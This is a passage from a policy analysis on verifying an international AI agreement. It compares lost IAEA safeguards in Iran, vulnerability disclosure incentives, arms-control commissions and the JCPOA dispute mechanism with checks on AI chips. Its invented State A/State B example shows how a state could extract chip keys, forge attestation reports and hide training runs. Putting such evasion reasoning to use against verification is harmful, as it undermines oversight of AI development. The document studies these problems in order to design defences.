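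Iran gave its reasons in a letter of 2 February 2026, saying that past attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow further cooperation. Grossi replied the next day that cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. The agency has maintained throughout that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

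Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Without access, the inspectors could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its report of 4 June, describes inspectors returning only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, on 1–3 June. According to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's November report, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June under which a final deal would address the enriched uranium, including by diluting it on site under the agency's supervision. Dilution would have given inspectors a chance to measure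 the stock, but Donald Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In his report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The reports of February, June and November all refer to 440.9 kilograms because the figure dates from June 2025. Perfil's *Rafael Grossi advirtió que el OIEA lleva más de un año* cites an earlier agency estimate that this is enough for up to about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency also can't locate 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about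 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran had still not let inspectors into the new Isfahan plant.

The Board met the following week but settled nothing. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the damaged sites, in a statement quoted in *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, a hostile account by the Iranian outlet ABNA24. Iran objects partly on security grounds, arguing that the United States could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. An American reward of $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work did not ease that worry. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Grossi has suggested "gradual measures"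 that would let inspectors return in steps.

Najafi has a point about how the gap began. The attacks broke the record, and the agency itself called its first withdrawal a safety decision. But the duty to repair a gap does not depend on what caused it, and Iran has withheld the reports and access the agency needs. An AI agreement should likewise oblige each state to help restore the record, whoever or whatever broke it. It also needs an answer to the security objection, because State A may reasonably fear that extra inspectors will map its data centres for an attacker.

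### What carries over to chips

Inspectors could recount State A's chips, but the count would not reveal what the chips had computed. Uranium taken from a container is missing afterwards, whereas a secret training run uses only time and electricity and leaves the number of chips unchanged.

| Question after a gap | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Is the declared stock still there? | Count, weigh and analyse it | Count the chips and check their identities |
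| Did anyone use it during the gap? | Look for a shortage, a change in composition, or traces on surfaces | Consult power and network records made at the time |
| Was the declared activity genuine? | Compare the plant's books with its products | Re-run parts of the work, if the state kept what this needs |
| Was there activity at undeclared sites? | Environmental samples and intelligence | Mainly intelligence |

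Nuclear inspectors have some experience of monitoring a process that they cannot inspect in the same way afterwards. Some heavy-water reactors are refuelled while running, and inspectors cannot reach the fuel between the core and the storage pool. From the late 1970s, as Whitlock recounts in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences*, engineers built monitors into these plants to record each discharge of fuel as it happened. If a monitor failed, inspectors could still look at the fuel in the pool. Computation is harder to check after a monitor fails because a run produces a file that its owner can copy, hide or delete.

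Of the nuclear inspectors' tools, seals would carry over best to AI verification. In the example, State A might have moved 5,000 chips to a hidden site while other machines forged their reports. A mechanical seal on each of its 10,000 racks, with cameras on the doors, would have made that much harder. The seals would not depend on the chips' keys, so they would still be useful on day 0. But technicians open racks to replace faulty parts, and each opening would need a witness or a new seal. Seals also would not reveal a secret run on chips that never moved.

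For inspectors to re-measure the work itself, the states would have to save records of it. During a declared run, State A could regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, along with the code and data used up to that point. It would send State B only a hash of each file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If the layer later failed, State A would give the files to inspectors, who would check them against the hashes on trusted computers. The inspectors would then pick a stretch between two saved copies and re-run it to see whether the first copy leads to the second. State B would have held the hashes since the run, so their dates would not depend on any key in a chip.

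This would preserve evidence only for declared runs. A state that trained a second model in secret would send no hashes for it, so finding that model would depend on power records and intelligence. If State A alone holds the power records, State B has to rely on State A not to erase them, as the agency agreed to rely on the inspected party in 2021. Regularly giving copies to State B, or to a body both states trust, would avoid that.

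Another IAEA practice would take little effort to copy. Some of its systems compare a plant's declarations with readings from the agency's own instruments in near real time, and notify the operator when the two match. The operator waits for that confirmation before taking a step that is hard to undo, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel. State A could likewise wait for State B's confirmation before deleting the saved copies from a run or scrapping old chips. The states also have to keep those copies long enough, because if each could delete its files after a year, there would be nothing to re-run from the first two months of a 14-month-old flaw.

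## Disclosing a flaw in shared verification equipment

Inspectors notice a broken seal or a dead camera by their next visit, but a flaw in a chip's key storage goes unnoticed until someone looks for it, and the first to find it may be a government that would gain from keeping quiet. In the invented example, day 0 was the day the news came out. If State A had found the flaw a year earlier and told nobody, State B would have kept trusting State A's reports for that year.

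### The finder's choice

Suppose State A's engineers work out how a chip's owner can extract its signing key. State A can report the flaw, stay silent, or use the flaw to hide a training run. If a prompt report counts as zero, silence pays when

G > pC + qH

- G is what State A gains by staying silent, including the costs of a report that it avoids, such as extra inspectors and doubts about its own past reports.
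- p is the chance that someone proves State A knew, and C is what that would cost State A.
- q is the chance that State B also finds the flaw and uses it, and H is the harm this would do to State A.

The same inequality applies to a state that uses the flaw, but the gain G is larger than for a state that only keeps the flaw secret. The probability of being caught, p, is also larger, because a secret run leaves traces in power records and staff memories. The penalty C is larger too, because other states punish cheating more harshly than secrecy.

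The numbers in this one-year example are invented, with 100 points equal to the harm to State A if State B secretly completes a large training run. Staying silent gains State A 20 points, 12 from avoiding reporting costs and 8 from holding the flaw in reserve. With p at 10%, C at 50, q at 10% and H at 100, the right-hand side is 15, so silence beats reporting by 5 points. Using the flaw gains 60 points. If p rises to 30% and C to 120, the right-hand side is 46, so using the flaw beats reporting by 14 points and State A cheats. State B would make the same calculation, and if both find the flaw, each may end up hiding runs from the other.

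The most uncertain number is q, but two 2017 studies of ordinary software give a starting point. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock*, estimated that somebody finds 15% to 20% of flaws a second time within a year. In the example, silence comes out ahead at 5.7%, breaks even at 15% and loses at 20%, so the difference between the studies is enough to change the answer. Using the flaw still comes out ahead at 20%, though only by 4 points. Neither study measures q exactly, since a second finder might be a harmless researcher, and State B would be unlikely to publish what it found.

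AI is probably raising q. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The statement does not specify whether both companies found the same flaws, but it warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". A few days earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), university researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of which they rated critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers.

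H depends on whose chips have the flaw. If State A designs its own chips and only those are flawed, State B cannot use the flaw to forge reports. The qH term is then zero, and State A does better by staying silent than by reporting, by 15 points instead of 5. Two states that use the same chip design have a stronger reason to report, but a single flaw then removes that layer of verification for both.

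### What governments have done with flaws

The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When a federal agency finds a flaw that the product's maker does not know about, an interagency board decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for intelligence, military or police work. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017, and its criteria match the inequality fairly well. Officials consider how widely people use the product and how much damage an attacker could do (H), how likely others are to discover the flaw (q), and how useful the flaw is for operations (G). They also consider how relations with companies and other countries would suffer if it came out that the government had known about the flaw (C).

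The process probably leads to many disclosures. The National Security Agency said in 2015 that it had released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. A later official report counted 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023 but gave no figure for flaws withheld. The charter exempts some flaws, including those covered by agreements with partners. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to open a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

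In qH, q has to include theft, because a retained flaw can do harm even when nobody rediscovers it. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used a Windows flaw, through a tool known as EternalBlue, for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it against computers in about 150 countries. Many of those computers did not have the patch.

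A national process like this is a poor safeguard for a treaty, because the board weighs one country's interests and no other party can check its decisions. The agreement should require each state to exempt flaws in agreed verification equipment from any such process and report all of them, including those it learned of through a purchase or from an ally.

The case of Crypto AG is less encouraging. This Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970 and had some of the machines weakened so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story in February 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

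Customers had grounds for suspicion long before that. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. Several governments suspended or cancelled contracts afterwards, but Iran went back to buying the machines almost at once, according to the CIA's own history as the *Post* reported it. If Crypto AG is typical, p can stay very low for decades and suspicion without proof has little effect. It may not be typical, since its customers had no inspectors and no agreed right to open the machines.

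An AI agreement could easily face the same worry, because one party's companies may have designed the chips that both parties use. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which NVIDIA denied having built. A state gains far more from staying silent about a flaw it planted than about one it found by accident, and an agreement should not let a state escape the consequences of planting a backdoor by reporting it.

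### Provisions that change the sums

The table uses the same invented numbers to show how four provisions would change State A's choice. A positive figure means that the option is better for State A than a prompt report.

| Provision | Silence | Using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | +14 |
| Safe harbour, cutting the cost of a report from 12 points to 4 | −3 | +6 |
| Penalty for proven concealment, adding 50 points to C | 0 | −1 |
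| Joint testing team with a 40% chance of finding the flaw first | +1 | −6 |
| Rewards for outside researchers, with a 25% chance of the same | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Safe harbour and penalty together | −8 | −9 |
| All four | −9 | −32 |

A safe harbour combined with a penalty makes a prompt report the best option by a clear margin, which no single provision does. The sizes of the margins apply only to the example, but the reasons behind them are more general.

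A **safe harbour** would protect a state that promptly reports a flaw. The other parties could not treat the report as an admission that the state had exploited the flaw, and the extra inspection it had to accept would be limited. This reduces a burden that reporting is certain to bring, so it encourages states to report even if nobody could ever prove concealment. The safe harbour should not cover cheating that inspectors later prove by other means, because a state could then cheat for a year and escape the consequences by reporting the flaw.

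A penalty deters concealment only in proportion to p, the chance of discovery. If p were 2%, as it may have been for Crypto AG's owners in many years, a 50-point penalty would reduce the value of silence by one point. A treaty duty to disclose supplies some of the penalty, because concealing a flaw in an essential layer would then arguably be a material breach, which lets the other side suspend the agreement. If State A misses the deadline by a week, and a late report brings the full penalty for certain while silence brings only a one-in-ten chance of it, State A will not report. The penalty should therefore rise gradually with delay, and a voluntary report should always bring a smaller penalty than discovery.

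Under **joint testing**, experts from both states attack the same chips in the same laboratory, so both states learn of a flaw at the same time. Testing reduces G because State A can't count on keeping the flaw secret for long. In the table, testing cuts the value of using the flaw by 20 points but the value of silence by only 4, partly because early discovery also shortens the time in which State B could use the flaw against State A. But it also teaches both states how to forge reports. Each state could also keep its best attacks to itself, so testing can't replace a duty to report.

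Rewards for outside researchers can work without outbidding a government, as long as the researchers find the flaw before the government does, or soon after. Top rewards for phone flaws run to millions of dollars, so a serious programme would cost little compared with a data centre. The law is a bigger obstacle. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 forbid people to pass unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. When engineers at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4j flaw to the software's American maintainers that year, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Both states would have to exempt verification equipment from such rules and let researchers test chips that they could not otherwise legally obtain.

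### Reporting duties already in force

Existing rules differ widely in what triggers a report and how soon it is due.

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | An accident that may spread significant radioactivity across a border | "Forthwith" | Affected states and the IAEA |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules from 11 September 2026 | A flaw in a product that someone is actively exploiting | 24 hours | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
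| China's rules on product vulnerabilities (2021) | A flaw in a network product | 48 hours | The industry ministry |

The nuclear convention was a response to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. Much of the pressure to comply comes from neighbours' radiation detectors, which can reveal an unreported accident. Nothing comparable would expose a state that had quietly found a flaw in a chip. The convention's most useful feature for an AI agreement is that every party, and the IAEA, must name a point of contact that is available at all times, so a state can send its notice through a third party if it prefers.

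The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But waiting for evidence of exploitation would not work for attestation, because forged reports pass every check and no one would learn that exploitation had begun. An AI agreement should instead require disclosure once there is credible evidence that someone could defeat the device.

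States would still have to judge what counts as credible, and one might withhold a half-finished result by saying its engineers were still confirming it. A second, later deadline could address this by running from the first written internal report, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. The duty to disclose also has to cover companies, because otherwise a government could avoid it by asking its laboratories not to tell it what they find.

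### Whom to tell, and in what order

In ordinary computer security, whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer fixes it, users install the fix, and the details are published last. Helping users early makes sense because they are the potential victims. In verification, the user is the state whose chips are being inspected, which is also the most likely attacker. Following the usual order would reveal how to exploit the flaw first to the state that the device is supposed to check.

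A better sequence, with illustrative deadlines, might be:

1. The finder writes down the full method and lodges a hash of the document with the joint commission. The hash reveals nothing, but it later proves what the finder knew and when, which settles whether it qualifies for the safe harbour.
2. Within 24 hours, the commission sends every party the same short notice at the same moment. It names the type of device and the check that has become doubtful, without the method.
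3. Over the next three days, inspectors copy power logs and camera recordings, and put seals on racks where they can.
4. The method then goes to a small repair team from both states and the maker.
5. Data-centre operators and the public get an explanation once a repair or substitute is in place, or after a fixed limit such as 90 days.

The Cyber Resilience Act has something like the short notice. In exceptional cases, a manufacturer can ask the national team to hold back the details, and ENISA then learns only the report's existence and general nature. The 24-hour deadline is not excessive for AI, because an average site in the invented example could finish a run as large as the MIRI draft allows within about two days.

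Even the short notice helps a cheat, because it shows where to look. In a two-party agreement the damage is limited, since after the notice neither state will accept the other's signature alone as proof. A cheat could still destroy old evidence, so inspectors should copy the logs before anyone else is told how to exploit the flaw. The problem is harder with 30 parties, because telling all of them at once makes a leak likely, while telling a few first gives those few a head start. Telling everyone at once still seems better, because a state that hears late will suspect that the others exploited the flaw in the meantime.

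The cryptography findings of December 2026 are a public example of staged disclosure. The companies told the American government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of sensitive government networks to move to newer encryption faster, without naming the flaw. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other offices issued a joint statement the same day, saying the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (The Standard, 2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, who confirmed that the government or the companies had briefed him on "something" and that he could not give the details.

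The secrecy held only in part. The *Financial Times* reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws and that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, was unaffected. That detail reassured RSA's users but also let any attacker rule it out. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint statement of 5 December as an effort to avoid repeating the "chaotic rollout" of the warnings, which had left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. An AI agreement could avoid some of this by settling the wording of a short notice in advance, including a plain scale of severity, so that agencies do not have to improvise on the day.

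### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started to set up a channel that could carry such notices. *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence".

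The announcements left out most of what a user of the channel would need to know. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the channel was meant to let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

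The November round added little about the channel. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump then announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't describe the guardrails or say when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in written statements from the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks. The questions about definitions and staffing seem to have stayed open.

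The channel, as announced, is a poor fit for a flaw in verification equipment. "Incident" most obviously means something that has happened, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, and a newly found flaw may not have harmed anyone yet. The cryptography findings came two weeks after Shenzhen, and Caputo and colleagues' account of that week mentions no warning to Beijing. Washington had no obligation to send one, and the worry about helping adversaries was a reason not to. The two countries share no verification equipment so far, so neither has had a reason to write a rule for it.

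The channel's vulnerability to political disputes is a more serious problem. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made limited use of it afterwards. If either government can close the line during a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports, it may be closed when someone finds a flaw, which would give a state that prefers to stay silent an excuse not to disclose it.

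The existing channel could still carry a first warning if the parties added a short annex. The annex would have to list flaws in verification equipment as reportable events, name technical offices that answer at any hour, and require each side to acknowledge a notice. It should also let a state lodge the same notice with a third party, as the nuclear convention does, so that the duty to notify continues if the hotline is suspended. The two offices would also need a way to confirm each other's identity without relying on the kind of cryptography that may have just failed.

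## Joint commissions that decide whether a layer has failed

Within a day of the short notice, both states know that something may be wrong with their chips, but they still have to agree on what follows from it. Arms control treaties usually gave such questions to a joint commission. Those commissions were good at writing procedures but much weaker at reaching findings that one side did not want.

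### Four things to settle

The commission would first have to decide whether the flaw is a real threat. Suppose a researcher needs two days at a laboratory bench to extract the key from one chip, and both states accept this result. State A can fairly object that nobody could do this to 720,000 chips. State B will answer that a cheat needs far fewer. Hiding 5,000 chips takes 5,000 keys, or 10,000 days of bench work, which a laboratory with 50 benches would finish in 200 days, less than half of the 14 months.

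They may also disagree about which devices and dates the flaw covers. State A will want a short period, whether or not it cheated, because every extra month discredits more of its evidence. The evidence about which devices are affected can also be circular. If the flaw arrived with a software update, chips that never installed the update are unaffected, but the record of which chips installed it consists of signed reports from the chips themselves.

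The commission will find it hardest to establish whether anyone used the flaw, and it cannot use the archived reports to find out. State A will treat the lack of evidence as a sign of innocence, which State B will not accept. The commission should probably leave this question until last, since the answer does not change how far State B can rely on future reports.

Finally, the commission has to classify the layer as trusted, trusted with conditions, or not trusted. One condition might be that a signed report counts only if the power log matches it and the seal on the rack is intact. The status determines how much extra inspection each state must accept, so the two may argue over it even when they agree on every technical fact. State A may also resist a finding of "not trusted" if one of its companies designed the chips, because that company could lose customers around the world.

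### Commissions that need both sides to agree

The United States and the Soviet Union created the model for these bodies in 1972, when they signed the SALT I accords on strategic weapons. One of the accords, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. Each side monitored the other mainly by satellite and took questions about what it observed to the Standing Consultative Commission. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) required at least two sessions a year, with more at either side's request. Under its 1973 regulations, the commission had an American and a Soviet component, each led by a commissioner, and the two commissioners took turns as chair. It had no neutral member. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, the American side followed instructions that the president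 had approved. The ABM Treaty let each party decide what information to give.

Within those limits the commission was useful. By July 1974 it had agreed on procedures for dismantling surplus weapons. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, testified that the United States had raised eight compliance issues and that he thought the Soviets had one legitimate complaint, about shelters over American missile silos. He credited much of the commission's success to a rule that kept its proceedings private, which let either side ask about an ambiguous situation without outsiders concluding that the treaty was collapsing. Graybeal had led the American side, and the senators were deciding whether to approve the next treaty, so he had some reason to judge the commission favorably.

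The commission did worse when one side had something to lose by agreeing. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Americans raised it in the commission in 1983, and the Soviets replied that the radar tracked objects in space (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*). Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar only in September 1989, after American officials had reportedly warned that a new treaty cutting long-range weapons would otherwise struggle in the Senate. The dispute lasted six years even though satellites could see the radar throughout, and State B could not observe State A's chips in any comparable way.

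The Special Verification Commission, which handled disputes under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles (the INF Treaty), did not reach even that result. In 2013 US diplomats began telling Russia that they suspected it had a banned cruise missile. The commission first met formally on the subject in late 2016, the United States identified the missile in late 2017, and the treaty ended in August 2019. Podvig and Woolf write that the United States never showed Russia the evidence, though it shared some with allies. State B might be in a similar position if a spy told it that State A had been extracting keys, because proving the claim could expose the spy.

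A commission that works smoothly can also be too accommodating. Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, Russia put several warheads on an existing missile, which the treaty would normally have prevented, and declared it a new type. The two sides agreed in their commission that Russia would mark the launcher and attach a red box to the missile's container so that inspectors could tell the versions apart. Podvig and Woolf consider this dispute well resolved, and the compromise probably did help the treaty survive. But two governments could declare a broken verification layer sound in the same way if that suited them both. This would be a particular problem in an agreement with 30 members if the commission's verdict bound the other 28.

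New START, which took effect in 2011, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission that also decided by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts that when the State Department reported Russia for non-compliance in January 2023, Russia had not met for a session since October 2021. Russia suspended the treaty the following month. When a body can act only if both sides attend, either side can block a decision by staying away, without openly vetoing it.

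### A biased instrument and an accusation of cheating

A faulty instrument can make a state that is complying with a treaty appear to be violating it. This happened with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which barred underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify it for many years, but both said in 1976 that they would respect the limit. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded by its instruments abroad.

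An explosion's seismic magnitude m rises with the logarithm of its yield Y, in kilotons:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Estimating the constants a and b requires explosions of known yield, and the Americans knew mainly the yields of their own tests in Nevada. A widely used formula for Nevada has a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. For the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, the seismologists Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine later found a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. The constants differ largely because the hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan.

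The Kazakh formula gives a lawful 150-kiloton test a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula converts that magnitude to about 470 kilotons, about three times the limit. The bias at that yield is 0.4 of a magnitude unit, though other estimates put it at about 0.35. American agencies corrected for too little of it. Even with a correction of 0.2, the lawful test would have looked like a test of about 260 kilotons.

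In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. In early 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20%, according to press reports at the time. The administration still repeated the accusation in 1987. It wanted the Soviets to accept on-site measurement, and the suspicion of cheating supported its case. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

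The two governments then ran the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and four weeks later, on 14 September 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The Americans put a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. Seismic stations recorded the same explosion from far away, so scientists could compare its magnitude with the yield measured on site. The result supported the seismologists who had argued for a large bias.

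The experiment also showed that each side could admit the other's scientists to a test site without revealing its own weapon designs. It could not establish the yield of every earlier Soviet test, because one explosion calibrates only one part of one site. It also did not end the argument over whether seismic or on-site methods were better. The verification protocol the two governments signed in 1990 provided for both, and the treaty took effect that December.

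The drafters had foreseen the problem in 1974. Their original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, for calibration. But this requirement would take effect only on ratification, so the two sides argued for years about a bias that exchanging those yields would have exposed.

An AI agreement could run into the same trouble with power meters. Suppose the chips at one of State A's sites draw 18 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment add 30%, bringing the total to 23.4 megawatts. If State B assumes the 10% overhead of its own, newer buildings, it will infer that the chips draw about 21.3 megawatts, which at one kilowatt per chip suggests nearly 3,300 undeclared chips. The states should therefore calibrate the meters jointly at each site when the agreement starts, before either has accused the other. The calibration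 would also help on day 0, when the states have to use the meters for some of the checks that attestation was providing.

### Deadlines in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Its drafters, who knew how long a dispute in a joint commission can last, attached a time limit to each stage:

1. A commission of all the parties has 15 days to resolve a complaint.
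2. Foreign ministers have another 15 days. A three-member Advisory Board can consider the complaint at the same time or instead. Each side of the dispute appoints one member, and the third is independent.
3. The commission has five days to consider the resulting opinion.
4. If the complaining state still believes there is "significant non-performance", it can notify the UN Security Council, which has 30 days to act.

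Hickey (2020), in *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, calculated that the time limits together let the old UN sanctions return after as few as 65 days. The commission could also meet within three days on an urgent matter, according to *Joint Commission*, a document from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), the last stage is a Council vote on whether to *continue* the sanctions relief. If the Council adopts no such resolution within 30 days, the old sanctions return. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but a veto here could only help bring back the old ones.

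The parties could extend the first two stages by consensus, which created a loophole. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) points out that the deal did not limit the number or length of the extensions. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 14 January 2020, and by 4 February the parties had extended the discussion indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. That was a political choice, and perhaps a sensible one, since the three governments wanted to save the deal.

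They went to the Security Council on 28 August 2025. The snapback mechanism would expire that October, according to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025), and this probably forced the timing. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions relief, according to Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed on 26 September, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

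So the procedure worked as its designers intended, but Iran called the vote illegal. Shipping Telegraph's *UN reimposes snapback sanctions on Iran over nuclear programme* quotes Iran's foreign ministry citing a joint letter with China and Russia, which said the Council could not act on a flawed notification. Davenport also reports that Iran said it would suspend its Cairo agreement with the IAEA. The governments that triggered the process had listed inspectors' lack of access among their reasons, and access did not improve. Iran's earlier conduct and the air strikes of June 2025 explain this more than the procedure does. Still, imposing a penalty on schedule does not repair a monitoring system, and it gives the penalized state less reason to help.

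### A ladder for ambiguous findings

Between ignoring a doubt and imposing sanctions there is room for smaller steps. The ladder that Baker and colleagues suggest has five:

- **Clarification.** The inspecting side asks questions, ideally through a standing commission.
- **Focused investigation.** It examines the doubtful site, company or activity more intensively, for instance by sampling more chips or interviewing more staff. The cost falls partly on the inspected state, which gives that state a reason to avoid careless mistakes.
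- **More intrusive checks.** Tests that normally return only a yes or no return more detail. More people see the inspected side's declarations, and in the end the inspectors may read its code.
- **Precautionary pauses.** In extreme cases, some or all of the data centres stop work during the investigation.
- **Partial penalties.** Other parties impose part of a penalty, or a full penalty with some probability, so that a state cannot add up many doubtful acts into a serious violation.

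The lower steps need some adjustment when a whole layer has failed. State A can answer questions about who had access to its chips and whether its laboratories knew of the attack, but State B can no longer check the answers against signed reports. A focused investigation depends on one place looking more suspicious than the rest, but a fleet-wide flaw makes all 40 of State A's data centres equally suspect. Inspectors would do better to choose sites at random or start with those where a hidden run would be easiest. More intrusive checks suit this situation well because they can replace some of the information the chips no longer provide.

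Partial penalties are poorly suited to the failure of a verification layer, because a penalty makes sense only for conduct that a state controls, such as hiding the flaw or refusing the extra checks.

### Three decision rules

The ladder helps only if somebody can decide to move up it. If State A says the layer still works and State B says it doesn't, the agreement needs a rule for what happens until the dispute is resolved.

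| Rule | Status of the layer while the states disagree | How a state could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Still trusted | Refuse to agree, or stay away from meetings |
| Neutral panel | Whatever the agreement provides until the panel reports | Delay appointments, or dispute the experts' neutrality |
| Automatic downgrade until both agree to restore trust | Trusted with conditions, or not trusted | Raise a weak or false alarm, or refuse to restore trust |

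An example with invented numbers shows why the starting position matters. Let 100 points again be the harm to State B if State A completes a secret training run, and suppose there is a 30% chance that State A would use a real flaw. If the flaw is real, relying on the layer exposes State B to an expected harm of 30 points. If extra inspection removes the danger but places a burden of 10 points on State B, a downgrade is worthwhile once the chance that the flaw is real passes one in three. Under consensus, State B must instead wait until State A concedes, which State A has a strong incentive not to do if it is cheating. The result depends on the guess about State A. If the chance that it would use the flaw were only 10%, a downgrade would break even only if the flaw were certain to be real.

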